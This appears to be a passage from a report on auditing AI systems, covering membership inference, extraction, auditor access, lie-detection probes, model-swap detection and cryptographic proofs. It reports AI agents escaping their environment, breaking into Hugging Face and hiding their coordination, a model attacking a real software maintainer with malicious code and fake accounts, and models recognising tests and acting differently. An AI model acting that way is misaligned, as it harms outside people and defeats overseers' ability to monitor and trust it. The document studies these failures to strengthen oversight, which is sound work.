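Membership tests on large language models have often done little better than chance, as *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found. Training even one such model is expensive, so most testers did not use shadow models and relied on weaker signals, such as the model's loss.

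Some papers still reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but they treated texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. A test could therefore succeed by detecting references to recent events, without detecting anything about the model's training. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that methods that never used the model could beat the published tests on such data.

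In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to find out whether stronger tests would work. They ran LiRA with 128 shadow models for each target and chose the training texts at random, so dates could not reveal which texts had been used. For models trained once on each text, as is common for large models, and with the amount of text usually recommended for their size, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise or fall steadily with size. A model trained once on about a million texts, far fewer than recommended for its size, reached 0.753. Repetition also made texts easier to detect, with the AUROC rising from 0.573 to 0.797 as one model was trained on the same data ten times.

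Even the most confident guesses were often wrong. For one model, Hayes and colleagues found that 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were in the training data. Half of the candidate texts were in the training data, so random guessing would have found about 500. The models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. But an outsider auditing a commercial model can't train 128 copies of it and will usually have to use a weaker test.

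The risk may be greater when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of sensitive documents. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) developed canaries for this case in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. To make them, the researchers ask a language model to write texts in the style of the private data, with settings that make the wording unusual but mostly coherent. These texts contain no real person's secrets, so an auditor can read them freely and repeat them in the training data.

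Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned a Google model with 12 billion parameters on emails from the energy company Enron. They also tested synthetic data, which companies sometimes release in place of real records, by training a second model on the synthetic texts and running the membership test on that model. The test detected canaries from the original training data, and the team could reconstruct some of their wording. So synthetic data isn't automatically private, even if none of its sentences match a real one.

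### Extracting text from a model

Extraction tests check whether a model will reproduce its training data. The tester usually gives the model the beginning of a document and compares its continuation with the original. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) applied this test to four commercial models, using 14 books. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, reproduced nearly the whole text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Most of the experiments were single attempts from the start of a book, so the paper treats its results as a loose lower limit on what the models had memorised.

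Tests that count only exact copies can greatly underestimate how much training text a model can reproduce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. The risk was generally higher for larger models. A model may also retain the text of a book it refuses to quote. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can bring back verbatim recall.

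Famous books are a poor guide to the risk for private records. Their text appears on many websites, so it may occur hundreds of times in the training data, while a patient's letter may appear once. Prompts that contain clues to the answer can also inflate estimates of memorisation, according to a warning cited in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). For example, a model given an employee's name and the company's web address may guess the email address even if it wasn't in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues account for correct guesses by counting how many more canaries the model completes from its training data than from a similar set it wasn't trained on.

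A text that is hard to extract from a model may still be open to membership inference. Hayes and colleagues couldn't extract any of the 713 training set members they had identified. They estimate that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. An audit therefore needs to report the two tests separately.

### Can a test prove that a model trained on a text?

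An author who sues an AI company may want to prove that it trained a model on a particular book. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that membership inference can't provide this proof. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, meaning the chance of getting the same result if the model hadn't been trained on the book. Measuring that rate requires models trained the same way but without the book, which an outsider doesn't have. Testing the model on the author's later books is a poor substitute because they differ in date and subject.

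Other researchers think an owner with many texts can do better. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed combining weak signals from a whole collection and comparing them with signals from similar texts that the owner never published, such as drafts. The comparison works only if the two sets are otherwise alike, and a finished article may differ from a draft in ways that affect the score. Researchers also continue to develop tests for single texts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that looks for phrases in a model's output that overlap with the text.

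The results from Hayes and colleagues support the sceptics on single texts, because more than a quarter of the texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data were not in it.

Zhang and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence that a model trained on a text. For the first, an author chooses one of 1,000 random codes and includes it in the text before publication. A model that hadn't trained on the text would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating that code as more likely than each of the other 999. This method doesn't work for texts that are already public. The second kind is a long passage that the model reproduces almost word for word. This shows that the model trained on a copy of those words, but the copy might have come from a review or another website.

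### Privacy harms outside the training data

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) distinguishes membership inference from attribute inference and data extraction, in which an attacker recovers part or all of a record. These attacks concern people in the training data, but a model can also reveal something about someone whose data it never trained on. A medical model might learn from other patients that people who take a certain combination of drugs usually have HIV, and an employer could use this pattern to infer a job applicant's HIV status. Differential privacy allows this inference because the model would have learned the same pattern if any one patient's record had been left out.

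Other harms arise when people use the system. A chatbot can guess where someone lives from the details they mention, and an AI agent can forward a confidential email that it read while doing a task. The company may also keep conversations for longer than it promised. A small ε or a failed membership test is not evidence that these harms are absent. To check whether an agent leaks confidential email, an auditor could put invented secrets in a test mailbox, give the agent ordinary tasks and look for the secrets in its messages to other people.

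## How much access, data and computing power does an auditor need?

The tools an auditor can use depend on what the company allows. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for bias by sending it two CVs that differ only in the name. An auditor needs the company's permission to read the model's activations, and a strong membership inference test may also require the model's training data and enough money to train more than a hundred copies of the model.

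### The argument over black-box access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that sending inputs and reading outputs isn't enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a rare failure. The auditor also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. A company that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

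White-box access lets an auditor run stronger attacks and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that a developer has tried to train away, since a small number of new examples may bring them back. Casper and colleagues say these methods are worth using even if the public will only ever have black-box access.

One example is a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only look for pandering in the chatbot's answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for tailoring its answers. In practice, a classifier may fail because it is too weak, and even if one succeeds, the model may not use the information in its answers.

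Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. In Anthropic's auditing game, where teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, the only team that failed was the one without the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it works the same way for any kind of model, carries fewer risks for the company, and produces results that reflect how the system behaves in use. The paper leaves open which audits need more access. Deeper access may not lead to better findings, since the investigator agent in AuditBench did best with tools that never read the model's activations.

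Companies have several reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak trade secrets or see personal data, and a competitor who obtained the weights would have a copy of the model. Even black-box access carries some of these risks, because people have used it to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations. Casper and colleagues add that a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management and lead to legal liability. They think safeguards could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level companies already face from employees, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

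### Trading one resource for another

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far data and computing power can make up for limited access. The experiments use a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. The probe receives whatever the auditor could see of the target model and learns from examples with known answers.

The researchers varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's output. Higher levels add the numerical score behind the output, then the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Data is measured by the number of queries, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe (the values that training adjusts). The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds and drew curves through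 the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve joins a combination with deep access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using a larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

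Access matters little here because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see. Suppose an auditor sends n queries, half for each group, and simply subtracts one acceptance rate from the other. The standard error of the result is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n/2}+\frac{0.25}{n/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1 for 100. The benefit of a larger probe may be less relevant to real audits, because a person can subtract two averages without training a network to do it.

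The second task was to catch a developer who gives false answers. The auditor sends a query, and the developer replies with the model's response to a different input. For example, if the auditor asks about an applicant the model rejects, the developer might run the model on a similar applicant it accepts. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that were hard to detect. They trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and kept about 240 to test the probes.

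With the prediction alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because an acceptance looks the same whichever applicant receives it. The score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05. Together, these gains imply an average AUROC of about 0.69 with full access. That average includes probes that had very little data, but an auditor would still want stronger evidence before accusing a developer, such as results from a method that verifies the answers directly.

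### Detecting lies in language models

The third task used four open-weight language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and had to say whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. With more access, it also received the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its reply, and with more still, the activations from up to six layers.

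Most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the probe was given, the one nearest the output. It added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table gives average AUROCs, and the top left figure is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

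Having 100 transcripts with one hidden layer was slightly more useful than having 3,000 without any. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Probes given only the text reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could make up for missing layers. Access requirements set by testing one model could therefore be too high or too low for another. The text scores are surprisingly high, given that the probes received only compressed word counts. They may have learned how these models phrase a lie on request, which wouldn't help detect lies a model tells without being asked to.

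Goyal and colleagues checked this by testing the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. Probes that used all the layers and all the data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on the new kinds. On the changed answers, their AUROC was about chance (0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral).

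More training data often made these results slightly worse, as did access to hidden layers for the changed answers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. Auditors who care about spontaneous lies should therefore give little weight to even a high score on instructed ones.

The other two tasks are also far from a real audit, since the classifiers were tiny and used synthetic data with five inputs. The charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than they would in a typical run. On the other hand, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. Access in these experiments extended only to the activations, not to fine-tuning or the training data, so the small gains from deeper layers don't rebut Casper and colleagues' case for that further access.

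I think the study's most useful advice is to set access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A regulator who wants to measure a fairness gap could ask for thousands more queries instead of fighting for access to the model's internals. But the extra queries would not help the regulator catch false answers without more access.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they worked under in unusual detail.

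The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

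The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't edit the transcript and rerun the model, the method that later gave Anthropic its best evidence about its own models' break-ins. The METR team could read the agents' reasoning but couldn't test whether a different instruction would have stopped them.

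The team initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. To check coverage, the team picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and found that the dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The extra data mattered because, until their third visit, the investigators had thought that a name on the board referred to a phase of a project, when it belonged to an agent that was organising much of the work.

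The investigators needed computing power to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They had other AI agents do the reading, which used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free. These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model gave a misleading analysis.

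OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers much of what the investigators couldn't examine. It traces the agents' unauthorised communication back to May and describes how they took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. It also says OpenAI's current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR's team didn't check these claims. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers, including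 the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged them itself. The Decoder reported that METR has acknowledged a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### Interfaces, secure rooms and embedded evaluators

A company can give an auditor deep access without handing over the weights. One way is a structured interface, through which the auditor sends requests that the company's servers carry out on the model. Some companies already let customers fine-tune models this way. In another version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Interfaces seem best suited to tests that many auditors want to repeat. Deciding which requests to allow is difficult because some combinations of internal values could let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues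 therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over individual requests.

Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, where they could have full white-box access on its machines. Nuclear inspection is a precedent. More than 300 experts from about 80 countries visit facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency. But working on site doesn't guarantee full access. METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices and still had to request each dataset.

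Embedded evaluators follow a model through its development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the main model in the incident was never meant for release, which supports its argument. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer.

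Access to people may matter as much as access to files. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he also expects embedded auditors to befriend staff and find it harder to criticise them. METR began to worry about its relations with companies after only six days on site.

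The model may also behave differently for an insider. Krywko describes research by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, which found that models tended to answer more cautiously when they identified the user as an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator with an employee's account should still repeat important tests as an ordinary user.

The main dispute is over what evaluators can publish. Amodei would let them publish their findings, but Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they are concerned about trade secrets. In *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an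 open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators have full editorial control and that their payment not depend on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that this would make evaluators independent, because many of the forum's member organisations share funders and have staff who used to work in the industry.

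OpenAI signed its first agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

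## How can an auditor know that the tools tested the real system?

An audit result applies to the system people use only if the auditor tested that system. The tested system may differ from the one in use, by accident or by design. A hosting company may save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. An update can change a system during an audit, as happened in a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook. A reseller may charge for one model and serve another. A company may give auditors different answers from those it gives users, or build an unfair model that appears fair when tested with explanation tools.

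A company can also clean up only the data that an auditor looks at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found. Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test.

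### Comparing answers with a reference model

The cheapest check compares the audited service with a reference, such as a copy of an open-weight model on the auditor's own computer. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the auditor sends both the same prompts and collects several answers to each. Identical models still give varying answers, so the test measures whether answers from different sources are less alike than answers from the same source. If P is the reference, Q is the service and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, the test computes

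$$D = \overline{k(P,P')} + \overline{k(Q,Q')} - 2\,\overline{k(P,Q)}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and one of each matches at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To see whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value that high, the test reports a difference.

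With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected when one model replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected about three quarters of the swaps.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but according to the paper, he didn't share the work with the company before publication.

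Those services have since changed, but the problem has continued. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three resellers of access to commercial models. At one of them, answers sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models' answers on two sets of hard questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service provides the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

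The method needs a trustworthy reference, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model. An auditor can still compare the interface the company provides for the audit with an ordinary customer's account. A difference would show that the company treats the two differently, but not which one behaves worse.

### Checking answers the company can't anticipate

A company can pass a fairness audit by changing very few answers. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each of two groups, and the gap between the groups' selection rates is one percentage point above the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so two changes are enough.

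An auditor can include check queries whose true answers are already known, for example from using the public service as an ordinary customer. If the company changes m of n answers and the auditor has k check queries, Godinot and colleagues give the probability of catching at least one change as

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

where q is the probability that the company can't recognise a check query. With 20 unrecognisable check queries, the auditor would catch two changes in 400 only 9.5% of the time. Hiding a gap ten points above the limit would take at least 20 changes, which the auditor would catch 64% of the time.

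Sometimes an auditor knows the right answer to a question but not the answer the company gives its users. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied auditors who hold a labelled dataset and become suspicious if the company's answers contain too many errors. They proved that if the company knows exactly what the auditor expects, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep the dataset private.

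Even with private data, simulated companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. More queries solved the problem for a model that detected smiles in photographs, but not for models that predicted employment. If unaltered models often make mistakes on a task, the auditor has to tolerate many wrong answers, and a dishonest company can hide its changes among them.

Godinot and colleagues make cheating harder by hiding from the company which answers the auditor will use. The company has to answer a long list of candidate queries before the audit. The auditor then looks up the answers to a secret subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones. With 40,000 candidates split evenly between the groups, lowering the gap by one percentage point takes at least 200 changes. That is the same proportion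 as two changes in a list of 400, but the gap in a random subset of 400 can easily differ from the overall gap by five points. The company therefore has to change many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the auditor more likely to catch it with a check query.

This protocol works only if a regulator can impose it. It also can't stop a company from changing its model after the audit.

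### Running the test on secure hardware

Secure hardware can tie a test result to a particular model. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the company loads its encrypted model into such an environment and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The environment computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It then runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the result, using a key that nobody can extract from the chip.

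The same method can also prevent the company from passing the audit with one model and serving users another. The company serves its users from another secure environment, which runs a model only if its hash matches that of the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the audit.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on Llama-3.1-8B, using Amazon's secure environments. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. They expect secure graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

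Memory limits forced the use of a 4-bit version of the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. The hardware can certify that a company made the 4-bit version from the 16-bit one, but not that the two behave alike. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several hardware environments of this kind.

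### A zero-knowledge audit, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that uses such proofs. In one example, a company has trained an image classifier on 1,020 photographs of flowers, and a copyright holder wants to know whether her picture was among them.

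The company publishes a commitment to each training photograph and to the finished weights. A commitment can be a hash of the contents combined with random data. It hides the contents, but the company can't later present different contents that match it. The company also proves that it produced these weights by training on these photographs.

The copyright holder specifies a computation that extracts numerical features from every training photograph and compares them with the features of her own. The company runs it privately and publishes only the answer.

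**Proof.** The company writes every step of the calculation as equations. To prove that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, for example, it shows that there is a remainder r from 0 to 4 for which

$$17 = 3 \times 5 + r$$

No such remainder exists if the company claims that the result is 4. The proof system combines millions of these conditions into statements that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the system compares them at a point chosen at random from q possible points, a false statement passes with a probability of at most d/q, which is tiny because q is vastly larger than d.

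Anyone can verify a proof in about 10 milliseconds without seeing the photographs or the model's weights. Verification checks the proof against the company's commitments, so the company can't run the calculation on a different model.

This audit cost $108 in computing time, or about ten cents per photograph. For a film recommendation system, checking whether the company had pushed an item down the rankings cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on how precise the result had to be. An audit that trained the recommender twice, to see how a change would affect its recommendations, cost $8,456. ZkAudit keeps the weights secret but reveals the model's architecture.

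### From small classifiers to large language models

Early proofs of fairness worked only on tiny models. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gave each customer a certificate that a decision would stay the same whatever the customer's sensitive attributes, as long as the other features changed by less than a stated amount. The customer could also check that the decision came from the same committed model used for everyone else. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) worked on much larger models because it didn't use predictions. It calculated a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates from the model's weights and a few population statistics, such as each group's average income.

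For language models, the usual aim is to prove that a committed model produced a given answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one such proof on a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2024 system. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a faster system and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time for one proof |
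|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, 2024 | One person's decision doesn't depend on a sensitive attribute | About 130 parameters | About 1.2 minutes (credit data) |
| FairZK, 2025 | A limit on the gap in selection rates | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| Sable, 2026 | A committed model wrote a whole reply | About 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026 | By default, the next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 seconds when proving 24 texts together |

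A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. An audit with 10,000 requests of this length would cost $640 and take one graphics processor 11 days. This is practical for an occasional audit but not for every reply, since a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text.

Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would give away a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights. But Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that it doesn't check how the model chose among likely words and would accept a reply the company had cut short.

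Proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, which language models don't normally use. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token 86.3% of the time. A company that wants to prove its answers has to serve the whole-number version of its model, and an auditor has to test that version.

Methods that need less computation check only part of the model's work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that randomly chosen layers were computed correctly, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. If an auditor checked 8 of 80 layers, a company that had altered a single layer would go undetected 90% of the time. A company that had substituted a smaller model would almost certainly be caught, because every layer would be different. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for audits on request, sampling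 for systems that answer a constant stream of queries, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust it.

Proving how a company trained a model remains much harder than proving that the model produced a given answer, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for models with up to 13 billion parameters. However, those times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, and training such a model takes billions of tokens.

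### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a company ran a certain calculation on certain data, but not that the calculation was a useful test. A lender could validly prove that its model has equal selection rates on a dataset in which both groups have the same incomes, but an auditor would learn little from this about the lender's real applicants. FairZK's guarantee covers any population that fits the statistics used, but someone still has to choose statistics that describe the people the model is used on.

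Someone may also have manipulated the data. ZkAudit can prove that a model learned from the committed records, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say it doesn't protect against such manipulation. A proof also wouldn't correct labelling errors like the recruiters' in the earlier hiring example.

Auditors can reduce these risks by choosing the test data themselves after the company has committed to its model, so that the company can't tune the model to the test. They also need to check that the committed model made the decisions people receive, using a proof or a hardware signature for at least a random sample of those decisions.

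### Models that recognise tests

Even if all these methods succeed and the auditor tests the right model, the audit can still mislead, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Some language models can tell test scenarios from real use when asked, but seldom mention this unprompted. If a model never mentions a test in a transcript, that is therefore weak evidence that it didn't recognise one.

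An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to separate a model's beliefs about a test from its willingness to do harm. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters. Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

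In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario with changes. Mythos 5 didn't attack less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that nobody real was involved therefore doesn't seem to explain the attack, unless the model didn't believe the prompt.

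Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better values, from recognising the test, or from both. Suppose that a model attacks in 10% of the runs in which it mentions a test and in 40% of the others. If it mentions a test in 80% of runs, the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 16\%$$

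In real use, where the model would have less reason to suspect a test, the rate could be closer to 40%. An audit report should therefore give separate rates for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. But the difference may have another cause, since the runs in which it mentions a test may also have the most artificial details. The auditor can check this by adding or removing those details and rerunning the scenario.

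More realistic tests help by removing obvious clues, such as four identical CVs under different names, but they can't establish that no clues remain, because a model may detect something the auditor missed. Realism also adds danger. A live internet connection makes a test more convincing, but it let Mythos 5 reach a real project. A simulated connection is safer, but the model may detect that it is simulated. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as when Claude models broke into real companies' systems while writing that everything was simulated.

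Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. Auditors can search them for failures, or replay the beginning of a real conversation and let the model continue. But a replay becomes artificial once the model calls a tool and the auditor has to invent the result. Records also can't show how a new version will behave before release, and they may contain few examples of a rare failure. The company usually supplies them, so the auditor has to check that none are missing, as METR did when it sampled messages from the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

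## Do checklists, test suites and certificates show that a system meets the law?

Even if an auditor tests the right system and gets a genuine result, someone must decide whether that result satisfies the law. That requires choosing what to measure, which cases to test and how good a result must be. The law also determines who may decide. Checklists, test suites and certificates fix some of these choices in advance.

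### From a number to a verdict

Suppose a university uses AI to detect cheating in online exams, which the European Union's AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The system flags 75% of the students who cheat and 5% of those who don't. In an ordinary exam, 20 of 1,000 students cheat. The developer's test set contains 500 recordings of cheating and 500 of honest work.

| Measure | Ordinary exam | Developer's test set |
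|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 94.6% | 85% |
| Flagged students who cheated | 23% | 94% |
| Accuracy of a system that flags nobody | 98% | 50% |

If the law required 90% accuracy, the system would pass in the ordinary exam and fail on the test set. Yet in the ordinary exam it is less accurate than a system that never flags anyone. A student accused of cheating would care most about the second row, because about three quarters of the students flagged in the ordinary exam are innocent. Testing can't determine how many false accusations are acceptable.

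Under the AI Act, the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must check a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and education, the provider does this itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on that list. A hiring tool can therefore go on sale without any outsider having tested it, although a national authority can later investigate and disagree with the provider's assessment.

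### What each kind of package contains

Model cards and checklists record a developer's own claims, which may be false. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that developers would publish with each model, listing its intended uses, test data and results for different groups. A checklist usually covers how the team worked, for example whether it considered disabled users. An auditor can look in these documents for claims to test, and a blank field may also be informative.

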